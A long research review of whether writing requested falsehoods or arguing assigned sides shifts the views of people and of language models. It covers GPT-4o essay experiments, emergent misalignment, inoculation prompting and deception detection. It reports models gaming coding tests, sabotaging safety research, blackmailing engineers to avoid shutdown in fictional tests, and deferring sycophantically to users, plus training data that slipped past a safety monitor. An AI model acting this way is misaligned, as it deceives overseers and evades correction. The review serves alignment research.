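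Brain measurements can check how acting affects people without relying on what actors say. *Theatre-Neuroscience*, a 2026 overview, describes research on how actors respond to material about themselves. In 2022, for instance, Greaves and colleagues found that actors' brains responded less strongly to their own names while they were rehearsing in character. This suggests that playing a role has a measurable effect while it lasts, but it doesn't show that a costume or a closing routine helps to end it. To test that, researchers could randomly assign half of a drama class to a routine for stepping out of the role, then an hour later measure everyone's response to their own name and ask them to report the result of a private die roll.

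Experiments on other kinds of speech give mixed indirect evidence. People who slanted a description seemed to distort their own memories less when they had an obvious outside reason to slant it, such as payment. But knowing that their side had been assigned by a draw did not fully protect debaters, and reminding law students of their role did little to protect them.

The difference may be that debaters and lawyers have to find reasons for what they say, whereas an actor with a script can deliver a villain's speech without finding any. If so, clear signs of performance would protect actors better than debaters, and an actor who improvises the villain's arguments would be at greater risk than one who memorizes them.

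## Language models within one conversation

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which stay the same throughout a conversation. The model produces each reply by continuing its context, which is the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. If a user asks for an essay praising a politician and then asks what the model thinks of him, the essay is part of the context for the second answer.

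An essay that a model writes can influence it only while the text remains in its context. A new conversation starts without the essay unless a user pastes it in or a memory feature carries over notes from earlier chats. A student who talks herself into supporting higher fees may keep that opinion for years, but a lasting change in a model would take further training.

### Essays for and against Vladimir Putin

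In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) ran a version of the induced-compliance experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In their first study, GPT-4o wrote one essay in each of 150 separate chats. Fifty essays argued that Vladimir Putin is a good leader, 50 argued that he is a bad one, and 50 were control essays about the normal distribution. For the Putin essays, the researchers told GPT-4o that it could argue either side but that they needed more essays on one of them.

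The researchers then told the model that the next task was unrelated, and that it should not base its answers on the earlier task but give its "true perceptions" of Putin. It rated him on four seven-point scales, including how good a leader he was and how good he was for Russia. They asked each question in a separate branch of the chat so that one answer could not affect another.

Ratings still shifted in the direction of the essay despite the instruction to ignore it. They averaged 1.04 standard deviations above the overall mean after a favourable essay, 1.03 below it after a hostile one, and almost exactly at the mean after a control essay. The effect size relative to the control essays was d = 2.16 for the favourable essays and d = 1.80 for the hostile ones.

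Lehr and colleagues point out that these effects are larger than those usually found in people, but comparing values of d makes the difference look larger than it is. All the chats came from one model, so the standard deviation used to calculate d reflects only how much that model's answers varied from chat to chat. Students differ from one another much more than that, so the same shift in points gives a smaller d.

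One of the team's pilot studies, with 50 chats per condition, gives a fairer comparison because it reports ratings in points. When GPT-4o had a choice of essay, it rated Putin's overall leadership at 5.14 out of 7 after writing a favourable essay, 3.97 after a control essay and 2.10 after a hostile one. The favourable essay raised the rating by about 20% of the scale's range. In the experiment in 39 laboratories, the gap in final opinion between students who freely argued for higher fees and those who wrote a neutral essay was about 6% of the range. By this measure the model's shift was about three times the students', whereas its effect size (d) was nine times as large. This comparison may still be skewed, because the students started so close to the bottom of their scale and the model in the pilot received no instruction to disregard the essay.

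The pilot also suggests that neither essay clearly contradicted GPT-4o's usual answer, since 3.97 is almost exactly "neither good nor bad". Writing either essay therefore created little of the inconsistency that dissonance theory requires.

### Whether choice matters to a model

In a second study, of 900 chats, Lehr and colleagues compared the prompt that offered a choice with one that ordered the model to write a particular essay, using wording such as "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin." They had expected no difference, because a machine presumably has no sense of having chosen.

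The ratings of Putin shifted under both prompts, but further when the model had apparently chosen. The gap between ratings after favourable and hostile essays was 1.76 standard deviations when the model was given an order and 2.32 when it was given a choice, an increase of about a third. Choice made ratings more favourable after a favourable essay (d = 0.98) and less favourable after a hostile one (d = 0.25). Lehr and colleagues attribute the difference between these two effects to a slight tendency for the choice prompt to raise all ratings of Putin.

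They also checked whether the model had simply written better essays when it could choose. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 rated 600 essays on clarity, how favourable they were to Putin, what their author seemed to think of him, and how satisfying a like-minded reader would find them. (The researchers had planned to ask about persuasiveness, but Claude consistently refused to call a pro-Putin essay persuasive.) Adjusting for these ratings reduced the effect of choice only from 0.56 to 0.53 standard deviations.

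The effect of choice was less consistent in the pilots. Most of the 12 pilots described supported it, but a few, especially those with weaker prompts, did so less clearly. In the pilot on overall leadership, choice strengthened the effect of hostile essays but made no difference to the effect of favourable ones, roughly the reverse of the imbalance in the main study.

Lehr and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has developed something that functions like a human self, though they stress that this does not imply consciousness. They accept that text in the context may explain why writing an essay shifts the model's later ratings, but argue that a shift caused this way should not depend on whether the model chose the essay.

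That argument is weak, because a system that predicts text could respond to choice without any drive to be consistent. In human writing, people who choose to praise a politician usually go on to speak well of him, while people ordered to praise him may not. Daryl Bem's outside observer draws the same inference about someone who freely writes an essay. GPT-4o could have learned this pattern from ordinary prose.

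The prompts also differed in tone. The one that offered a choice gave a polite reason for wanting a particular essay, while the one that gave an order was brusque and insistent. Adding a polite order and a rude offer of choice would have helped to separate the effect of tone from the effect of choice.

### People or the literature about people

A model might also show the effect of choice because its training data describes that effect. Psychologists have reported since the 1960s that choice strengthens attitude change, and GPT-4o's prompt closely follows the script of their experiments. The 39 laboratories found almost no such effect in students, but their results appeared only in 2024. GPT-4o's results were closer to the older findings than to those from the 39 laboratories.

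The result is not independent evidence for the theory that choice matters in people, because the model was trained on decades of articles reporting that it does. Eddie Harmon-Jones, one of Lehr's co-authors, has nonetheless cited the result in defending the theory against the large replication.

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, provide some evidence that models copy biases they read about. They tested GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Before deciding whether to accept a series of gambles, most instances of the models read the abstract of one of three papers, which estimated that people weigh losses 1.96, 1.31 or 1.07 times as heavily as gains. The models showed more loss aversion when the paper reported more of it, even though they had read that it was a bias.

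The prompt in that experiment told the models to answer using only the information provided, so they may just have been following instructions. Another of the experiments avoids this problem. The researchers invented two currencies of equal value and told the models, for instance, that people prefer 12 units of the first to 11 of the second. Anyone would choose the larger amount, so this is no evidence that people like the first currency better. The models still came to favour the first currency in their own choices, so they evidently copied human behaviour without working out what it implied.

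The prompts in both experiments described the human behaviour, so neither experiment shows that GPT-4o reproduced the effect of choice from articles it had seen in training. Researchers could test that by disguising the experiment so that it no longer resembles the published script, then checking whether the effect still appears.

### Who wrote the essay

The sharpest criticism came from Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They repeated the first Putin study three times, adding chats in which the user's message supplied the essay instead of GPT-4o writing it. In every version, the ratings shifted in the direction the essay argued, even when the model hadn't written it. So the shift can be explained without assuming that the model wanted to justify its own behaviour.

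This is strong evidence about the first study but does not address the second, because Cummins and colleagues did not vary choice. They argue more generally that small changes in a prompt often have large and puzzling effects on models, and that sensitivity to choice may be another example.

In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) said they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, and that new data refuted their critics' evidence. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Both accept that text in the context changes the model's ratings, and neither thinks the model feels uncomfortable. They disagree about whether the added effect of choice should be described with a psychological term.

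No direct repeat of the Putin experiments on newer models seems to have appeared, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

### Theories built into simulated people

A team led from Google DeepMind used a language model to simulate the participants in classic experiments. Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, gave each simulated person a personality, a set of memories and a fixed series of questions to work through before acting. The questions came from one of three theories:

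- The Festinger version looked for any conflict among the person's attitudes, beliefs and actions, then chose a way to resolve it.
- The Aronson version, named after the psychologist Elliot Aronson, reacted only to conflicts that threatened the person's view of themselves as moral or competent.
- The Bem version asked what kind of person they were, what kind of situation this was, and what such a person would do in it.

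A fourth version used the same model, Gemma 2, without any theory. In a rerun of Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment, the simulated people turned pegs and then, for either $5 or $200, told the next participant that the task was enjoyable. A control group only described how they had found the task. All of them rated the task from −5 to +5. Each condition had 50 simulations.

| Who rated the task | Small payment | Large payment | Control |
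|---|---|---|---|
| People in 1959 ($1 or $20) | +1.35 | −0.05 | −0.45 |
| Festinger version | +0.92 | +0.09 | +0.22 |
| Aronson version | +0.77 | +0.39 | −0.81 |
| Bem version | +0.94 | −0.02 | −0.46 |
| Plain model | +1.15 | +1.33 | +0.40 |

Simulations of all three theories reproduced the finding that people who lie for little money rate the task more highly. They also reproduced the main results of two other experiments, including one in which people who expected to have to eat a worm often still chose to when they were offered a way out. Because the simulations succeeded for every theory, they can't show which one is right.

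The simulations were also almost certain to succeed, because Matyas and colleagues adjusted them by hand until the theories produced the known results. At first, many simulated people enjoyed turning the pegs and treated it as meditation. The researchers had to insert a memory of finding it tedious and state repeatedly that $5 was a small amount. The Festinger version even included an explicit reminder that people usually rationalise what they have done. The researchers openly acknowledge these adjustments and regard them as a finding, because they reveal unstated assumptions in the original theories.

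The plain model is more informative about language models themselves. Its ratings were 0.75 and 0.93 points higher in the two paid groups than in the control group, which is well beyond chance, although Matyas and colleagues write that it showed no attitude change in any experiment. It did fail to show the effect of low pay. The model's opinion may have moved toward the falsehood it had agreed to tell, regardless of how much it was paid. Being paid may also have made the whole session seem more pleasant, and the experiment can't separate these two explanations.

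### Models that debate each other

Arguing one side can also affect how strong a model rates its case. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten models argued assigned sides in 60 debates on six policy motions. Each model wrote an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech, and privately estimated its chance of winning after each one.

The models' average estimate of their own chance of winning was 72.9% after the opening speeches, before either side had seen the other's case. It rose to 83.3% by the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both models finished by estimating their chance at 75% or more, although the two chances can't add up to more than 100%.

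Prasad and Nguyen also had models debate identical copies of themselves, since a model might have had good reason to think it was better than a different opponent. The models' average estimate of their chance of winning should then have been 50%, but it started at 64.1% and rose to 75.2%. When the models were told their chance was exactly 50%, their average estimate started there but still rose to 57.1%, mostly between the first and second speeches.

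Human debaters are overconfident too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a 2007 study in which college debaters gave themselves a 65% chance of winning on average, though their estimates varied much more than the models' did. The models grew more confident after reading their opponents' objections, whereas an hour of argument at the debating tournaments described earlier did not clearly widen the gap in confidence between the two sides.

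One likely reason is that the model gave each estimate right after a speech arguing that its own side was stronger, and a high number is the natural continuation of such a text. The first estimate came after the opening speech, so some of the initial overconfidence may have the same cause. Measuring how much would have required an estimate before the model wrote anything.

These results measure the models' confidence in winning, not whether they believed the motions were right. The models' written reasoning for their estimates also sometimes did not match the numbers they gave. All ten models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may estimate their chances more accurately.

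### Standing by an earlier answer

The most important case for honesty is a model that has said something false and is then sincerely asked about it. Two sets of experiments come close to testing this.

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked Gemma 3, a small Google model, to pick a city's correct latitude from two options. They then either told it what another model had supposedly answered or gave it no advice, and asked for a final answer. In half the conditions the model could see its first answer, and in the other half the researchers replaced it with "xx".

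Gemma 3 changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see that answer and 32.5% of the time when it could not. It never changed a visible answer unless it received advice that contradicted it, but it gave such advice too much weight. GPT-4o showed both tendencies as well.

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, recorded how eight models judged 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale. They then presented each dilemma again with a false note such as "Note that your previous answer was X", where X was a position the model had not favoured. GPT-4o came to prefer that position 91% of the time. On a smaller set of dilemmas, dropping the word "your" from the note cut the rate from 81% to 13%.

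Newer models were much harder to fool. The same kind of line fooled GPT-5.4 in 12% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 19% and Qwen-3.7-Max in 42%, so the Putin results might not be as large today.

When the planted line had led a model to adopt a new position, Wang and Koch presented the line again, together with an argument for the model's original view. GPT-4o still preferred the planted position in 26% of these cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 47% and Qwen 2.5 in 86%. The second prompt was independent of the first, so the model had no record of having adopted the position. The percentages therefore measure how often the planted line outweighed a counterargument. They don't show whether a model would defend a position it had already stated, although Wang and Koch compare the result to people defending a commitment.

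These experiments suggest that a model will often repeat an earlier answer if nobody questions it. However, Gemma 3's task was to answer correctly, and moral dilemmas have no agreed answer. A falsehood written on request differs from both because the request stays in the context and shows that the text wasn't a sincere answer. People who slanted a description for pay seemed to distort their memories less, and a visible request might protect a model similarly. It did not fully protect GPT-4o, whose ratings of Putin shifted even though the assignment was still in its context.

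Models' answers to factual questions may be harder to shift than their opinions. When Wang and Koch gave models arguments for the wrong answer to 17 factual questions, Qwen-3.7-Max did not move toward the wrong answer at all. A direct test would be to have a model write a convincing article around a false but checkable claim, then ask it plainly whether the claim is true. Comparing its answers with those from fresh conversations would show how much writing the article changed them.

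### How the models differ from people

Models have no obvious counterpart to the discomfort that dissonance theory relies on, but discomfort did not explain the students' change of mind about tuition fees either. Self-persuasion is an easier explanation to apply to models. An essay full of reasons to admire Putin makes a model more likely to rate him favourably, much as a good argument for higher fees may sway the student who thought of it. But a student has to think of the argument or pay attention to it, whereas a model's own essay enters the context in the same way as one supplied by the user.

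Memory works very differently in language models than in people. A driver who invents a deer may forget a year later that she made it up. A model doesn't need to reconstruct what was said, because it can read the exact words for as long as they remain in the context. However, it is weak at telling whose words they are. A person who hears that she gave a certain answer yesterday can search her memory and object. A model in a new conversation has only the label saying that the answer was its own, and GPT-4o usually accepted that label.

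Models also tend to agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. When Wang and Koch attributed the planted position to the user, GPT-4o adopted it 44% of the time, compared with 17% when they attributed it to another AI. In people, a listener's opinion mattered most when the speaker trusted the listener. The models had no evidence that the user was the better judge of a moral dilemma, so the label alone seems to have caused the difference. In GPT-5.4, labelling answers as its own rather than another AI's made a difference of only 5 percentage points.

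A tendency to please users could also explain part of the Putin results, since someone who asks for a favourable essay may seem to like him. But it doesn't explain the effect of choice well. A user who insists on praise for Putin sounds more like an admirer than one who just needs more favourable essays, yet the ratings shifted less when the model was ordered to write the essay than when it was given a choice.

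Models were influenced more when several others agreed. In Wang and Koch's last study, a model judged a dilemma, read arguments from three copies of itself that had been assigned positions, and then judged again. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 kept their first view when two of the three copies opposed it, but became less confident in it when all three did. Unanimity also mattered in the human experiments, where three listeners who agreed could bias the memory of a student who had written nothing.

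## Language models in training

Training resembles human practice more closely than a conversation does, because it changes the model itself. To fine-tune a finished model, developers collect prompts paired with the replies they want. A program then adjusts the weights in small steps to make those replies more likely. The same weights produce all the model's other replies, so training on thousands of false advertisements could also change how the model answers a question about tax. Unlike an essay in the context, a change to the weights carries over to every new conversation.

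Fine-tuning pushes a model toward the replies in its examples whether or not the model feels anything. Garrett and colleagues suspected that people's selfish lies grew because lying gradually felt less bad, but a model's replies can change without guilt, boredom or a growing sense that nobody is checking. The effect on the model's honesty depends on how far the training spreads from the kind of example it learned on to other kinds of question.

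### From insecure code to unrelated answers

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of an assistant writing code with flaws that an attacker could exploit. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The team called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) also found it in reinforcement learning, where a program rewards some of the model's own attempts instead of giving it replies to copy. This is closer to how a debater practises.

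Fine-tuning can make a model misaligned even when the training examples are neither harmful nor false. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on replies expressing unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and the model became misaligned. This did not happen when they trained it on replies expressing popular tastes.

One reason may be that a broad change is easier to learn than a narrow one. In principle, a model could learn to write insecure code and otherwise stay the same. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) found that a narrow solution of this kind exists, but reaching it required a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The broad solution fitted the training examples better and was less sensitive to small disturbances.

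### Dishonesty after training on wrong answers

A model that openly says it wants to rule the world may be sincere, so malicious answers are not necessarily dishonest. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore tested honesty directly in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on answers to coding, maths or medical questions. Each subject had separate sets of correct, subtly wrong and seriously wrong answers.

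They then gave the models two existing tests, MASK and DeceptionBench. MASK first uses a plain question to find out what a model believes, then gives the model a reason to say otherwise, such as having to sell a product that may contain harmful substances. DeceptionBench checks whether a model's final answer contradicts its written reasoning and the answer it gives when asked plainly. Before any fine-tuning, Llama's deception rate on DeceptionBench was 26.9%.

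| Subject of the training answers | Deception rate after correct answers | After subtly wrong answers | After seriously wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 24.7% | 31.6% | 26.8% |
| Maths | 24.0% | 24.3% | 31.1% |
| Medicine | 22.2% | 29.4% | 34.5% |

Every set of wrong answers led to more deception than the correct set on the same subject, by 0.3 to 12.3 percentage points. Judging from the percentages, each model faced no more than about 180 scenarios. The largest difference, for medicine, is about 22 scenarios and is probably not due to chance. Several of the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

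The differences on MASK were larger. On questions about facts supplied in the prompt, the honesty score was 56.9 after training on correct maths and 34.3 after wrong maths, and 55.1 after correct medical advice and 38.0 after wrong advice. When the prompt asked for disinformation, the score was 71.2 after secure code and 36.8 after insecure code, but training on wrong maths raised the score on these questions.

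Real training sets are more likely to contain a few bad examples than to consist entirely of them. To imitate this, Hu and colleagues mixed wrong medical advice into ordinary examples of an assistant following instructions. When 1% of the mix was wrong advice, the MASK honesty score of another small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, was 25% lower than before fine-tuning, and Llama's was 8% lower. The paper's headline claim, that 1% bad data cuts honesty by more than 20%, therefore holds for Qwen but not for Llama.

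| Share of wrong medical advice | Deception rate, Qwen 2.5 7B | Deception rate, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9% | 25.7% |
| 2% | 22.8% | Not given |
| 5% | 25.0% | 21.1% |
| 10% | 26.1% | 26.0% |
| 20% | 26.3% | 23.5% |
| 30% | Not given | 30.6% |
| 50% | Not given | 26.7% |

Qwen's deception rate rose steadily with the share of wrong advice. Hu and colleagues concluded that Llama needs about 30% wrong advice to show a clear effect, but the 30% result looks more like noise than a threshold, because at 50% Llama's deception rate was only one point above its rate with no wrong advice. Wrong advice did not noticeably lower either model's scores on standard tests of knowledge, maths and coding, so the damage to honesty, where it occurred, was not part of a general decline. A developer who ran only those tests would miss it.

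The team also simulated a model that learns from satisfied users. Llama played a therapist in 50 kinds of situation, such as a recovering alcoholic with a strong urge to drink, and GPT-4o-mini played the users and rated the conversations. Some of the simulated users were "biased", meaning they had unhealthy or unethical wishes. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on the 10,000 conversations that users had rated highest. Its deception rate was 27.9% when none of the users were biased, 30.5% when a tenth were, 28.8% when a fifth were, 33.5% when half were and 36.5% when all were. People who slant a description to suit a listener may later misremember it, but the model in this experiment seems to have learned something more general about pleasing people.

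### When somebody asked for the bad example

In the experiments with wrong advice, the training examples presented it as a normal reply. A debate speech or a villain's monologue differs because the prompt includes a request for it. Betley and colleagues tested whether this matters by again training a model on insecure code, this time with prompts explaining that the code was for teaching. Tan and colleagues report that the explanation prevented the model from becoming broadly misaligned. In tests by Tan's team, however, such models still wrote insecure code about as often as those trained without the explanation.

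In October 2025, two teams turned the idea into a general method called inoculation prompting. They train the model on examples that include an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. If the method works, the model shows less of the behaviour than if it had been trained on the same replies without the instruction.

Tan and colleagues demonstrated this with two harmless habits. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on maths answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. When trained with no special instruction, the model learned both habits. When every training prompt told it to respond in Spanish, it wrote 75% of its test replies in English and capitals. When every training prompt asked for capitals instead, it wrote 96% of its test replies in Spanish without capitals. The test prompts asked for concise answers. Without that request,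 the figures were 35% and 100%, so the method worked less reliably when the training prompts asked for Spanish.

The team then added one sentence, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", when training models to write insecure code, cheat at simple tasks, or express unusual tastes. The sentence greatly reduced misaligned answers in all three cases. When the team tried different wordings with insecure code, sentences containing "malicious" brought misaligned answers close to zero, while "You are evil" reduced them much less. Like the models in the teaching experiment, these models kept the narrow habit and still wrote insecure code or expressed unusual tastes when tested without the sentence.

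A second paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), targeted the narrow habits themselves. Some of its examples taught reward hacking, which means getting a good score without doing the intended task. For example, a program might return the one answer that a test checks for and fail on everything else. The researchers trained Qwen 2 7B only on solutions that cheated this way and added a request for such cheating to the prompts. With two of the four requests they tried, the model solved more problems properly after training than before.

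Another of their experiments concerns honesty more directly. They fine-tuned a small Google model, Gemma 2B, on conversations in which a user proposed an answer for the greatest common divisor of two numbers and asked if it was right. The user was always right, and the assistant replied with praise and a worked solution. Afterwards the model also tended to agree with users who were wrong. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts reduced this false agreement, usually with a small loss of skill at the task. But the method is hard to rely on because it is so sensitive to wording. Changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction much less effective, and so did telling the model to say that the user was correct.

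Anthropic reported the most realistic test in November 2025, in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. A Claude model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination, as Anthropic's *The persona selection model* recounts. Explicitly asking the model to cheat during training reduced this wider misconduct by 75% to 90%, according to *Conditional misalignment* (2026). That paper also reports that Anthropic has begun using the technique to train its production models.

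### What the request changes

Anthropic explains the result by comparing the assistant to a character. Before it becomes an assistant, a model learns to predict text, including dialogue by many kinds of people, and so it learns to continue the words of honest and dishonest people alike. On this account, later training selects and refines one such character. If the character cheats when nobody has asked it to, the most likely explanation is that it is malicious or subversive, and malicious characters do other bad things. Cheating on request is only weak evidence about the character. The company compares this to the difference between a child learning to bully and a child learning to play a bully in a school play.

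This is close to Daryl Bem's account of how people infer their own attitudes. But being ordered to argue for higher fees did not change students' opinions, so his account seems to describe model training better than it describes students.

In Tan and colleagues' more mechanical explanation, a request makes the reply less surprising. Suppose a reply consists of one word, and the model gives that word a probability of 0.001 after an ordinary question but 0.9 after a prompt that asks for it. In standard training, the push toward the word is proportional to one minus its probability, which is 0.999 without the request and 0.1 with it. With the request, the model already does most of what the example demonstrates, so training changes it less.

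The two explanations overlap, because a prompt that makes bad behaviour unsurprising also makes it weak evidence about the model's character. Several results fit either one. When Tan and colleagues told a model that its code often had subtle errors, training on insecure code did not misalign it much. A nearly identical prompt that did not mention the errors gave no protection. Wichers and colleagues found that requests that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally protected better against it afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases.

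Other results are easier to explain by how unexpected the training answers were than by the model's character. In one of Tan's experiments, the researchers first taught a model that someone called Alice speaks German, then fine-tuned it on German answers under the prompt "You are Alice". It did not start speaking German in other roles, but a model that had not been taught about Alice did. In a related experiment, a name worked well in one case and weakly in another, so the effect isn't dependable.

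GPT-4.1 was instructed to love owls and then wrote lists of numbers. Another copy of the model, after training on those lists, named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from about 10%. Telling the second copy during training that it loved owls prevented the rise, and so did telling it that it hated owls, but telling it that it loved birds did not. Telling a model that it hates owls is unlikely to explain away a liking for them, and Tan's team suspect that the prompt worked simply because it contained the word "owl".

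But the surprise explanation doesn't easily account for one result from Wichers and colleagues. Before training, none of their requests made Qwen 2 7B cheat on the coding problems, yet the requests worked. Perhaps they raised the probability of cheating, but not enough for any cheating to appear. Neither explanation yet reliably predicts which wording will protect a model.

Fine-tuning a model on synthetic documents may also be a poor substitute for a request. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), such fine-tuning did not inoculate models against misalignment from reward hacking.

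### When the protection fails

Requesting a bad behaviour during training can hide the behaviour without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* describes models that behave well in ordinary tests after inoculation but become misaligned again when a prompt resembles their training. In one experiment, prompts such as "When roleplaying, be funny!" brought back a persona modelled on Hitler. So did a prompt with the opposite meaning, which told the model never to adopt unexpected characters, and others that merely shared a few words with the training instruction. Tan and colleagues saw something similar in the models that had written insecure code for teaching. Given the prompt "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", these models gave misaligned answers a small fraction of the time, while the original model did not.

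Training a model on a mix of requested reward hacking and good examples can produce more misaligned answers than training it on requested reward hacking alone. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 970 examples. When all of them were reward hacking that the prompt had requested, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under that same prompt, about the same as before training. When only a fifth were requested reward hacking and the rest were the model's own normal answers under a normal prompt, the rate under the reward-hacking prompt rose to 15.7%. The rate under the normal prompt did not change.

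The researchers think the good examples help the model link the request to the cheating, because they show honest work without the request. If every example contained the request, the training data wouldn't show whether the two were connected. This matters for requested falsehoods because developers normally train models on a mixture of tasks. Developers want a model to write false text only when asked. In this experiment, however, the prompt also brought out bad answers to questions unrelated to the request. If the same happened with fiction, a user who asked for a villain's speech might get worse answers to sincere questions later in that conversation, much as some bankers may have cheated more only after thinking about work.

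In early experiments by Wichers and colleagues on coding and on rude replies to Reddit posts, the protection also seemed to weaken with longer training. They found that inoculation made two of six models more likely to misbehave when asked to, which would make those models easier to misuse.

Labelling a text as fiction, the most familiar sign that it is not the writer's own claim, does not guarantee that it is safe to train on. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data could pass a safety monitor and still make a small research model misaligned, mostly through fiction and role-play. A Claude model wrote the data for this purpose over many attempts, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of ordinary stories.

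Ordinary fiction may also influence models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) discusses earlier tests in which models facing fictional dilemmas sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. According to the news article *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”*, Anthropic thinks this behavior came mainly from internet text that portrays AI as evil, including science fiction. The company suggests further training on stories in which an AI behaves ethically. Its explanation concerns misconduct rather than lying, and the stories about evil AI were not written by a model on request. Those stories may influence models because they describe AI systems and so suggest what kind of character an AI assistant is, whereas a request for a speech by a medieval poisoner suggests much less about that.

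### Reflex, changed belief or lie

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Its honesty standards apply to sincere assertions, not performative ones, so arguing an assigned side, writing a persuasive essay or playing a role that the user has set up does not count as lying. This gives developers a clear aim, but checking whether a model has met it is harder, because a false answer after training can have several causes.

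Suppose developers fine-tune a model on hundreds of articles, written on request, claiming that a bridge opened in 1931, when it opened in 1937. Later a user asks when the bridge opened, and the model answers 1931. It may have learned to produce that year automatically whenever the bridge comes up. The training may have changed what it believes, in which case the answer is wrong but honest. It may have taken the question as a cue to continue the fiction. Or it may still represent the true date and be trying to mislead the user, which would be a lie.

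In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain why researchers struggle to tell strategic deception from misleading behavior that is merely reflexive. They contrast an opossum that misleads a predator by instinctively playing dead with a poker player who bluffs because of what she expects an opponent to believe. A model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice is probably more like the opossum. Researchers can test this by varying the situation and seeing how the model's behavior changes.

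| Explanation for the false answer | Does the model give the true answer in other settings? | Does the answer depend on what the user would believe? |
|---|---|---|
| Reflex | Often, if the cue is missing | No |
| Changed belief | No, it repeats the error however the question is put | No |
| Role-play | Yes, once somebody ends the role-play | Only as part of the role |
| Lie | Yes, when it has no reason to mislead | Yes |

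These tests can fail because a model that is keeping up a lie may also lie in answer to follow-up questions, which would look like a changed belief. If the model writes in its reasoning that it intends to deceive, that can show it is lying, but models don't always write down what drives their answers.

A prompt can also change what a model appears to believe. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company, and then had great difficulty getting it to identify itself as Gemini. Telling it only to pretend to be Qwen had a different effect. They concluded that the first prompt had probably changed the model's belief about itself, so its false answers were better described as honest. An experimenter who assumed that this belief had not changed would have counted those answers as lies.

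This matters for interpreting the scores that Hu and colleagues reported. Smith and colleagues examined MASK, including the questions on supplied facts that produced some of the largest drops. One of these questions casts the model as a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether a facility is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its posture and steady voice, as though it were writing a scene. MASK would count that reply as dishonest. Most of the Google models they tested judged most groups of MASK prompts to be much less realistic than prompts from actual users. When the researchers told a model in one of these scenes that it could stop role-playing, it almost always stopped.

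Llama may have scored lower after training on wrong answers partly because it had become more willing to play a deceitful character. That explanation is incomplete on its own, because the models trained on correct answers faced the same prompts and scored higher. Training on wrong maths or medical advice evidently changed how the model handled these situations, but it is less clear that it changed the model's willingness to lie to a real user.

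None of the training experiments described here fine-tuned a model on requested falsehoods or one-sided essays and then tested its sincere answers. The experiment on agreeing with users comes closest, because it measured how often the model confirmed something false. Wichers and colleagues also trained a model on persuasive replies to Reddit posts, but measured how persuasive and rude it became and did not test its honesty.

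A direct test would train three copies of a model. The first would train on false articles, with a visible request for a false article in each prompt. The second would train on the same articles, presented as answers to ordinary questions, and the third on true articles. Researchers would then ask all three about the claims in the articles, about unrelated facts, and about matters where a lie would help the model complete a task. They would ask in fresh conversations and again after a request like those used in training, where problems tend to reappear. If the first copy got only the articles' claims wrong, its beliefs or reflexes would have changed. If it answered plain questions correctly but misled users more often than the third copy did when a lie was useful, practice at requested falsehoods would have made it less honest.
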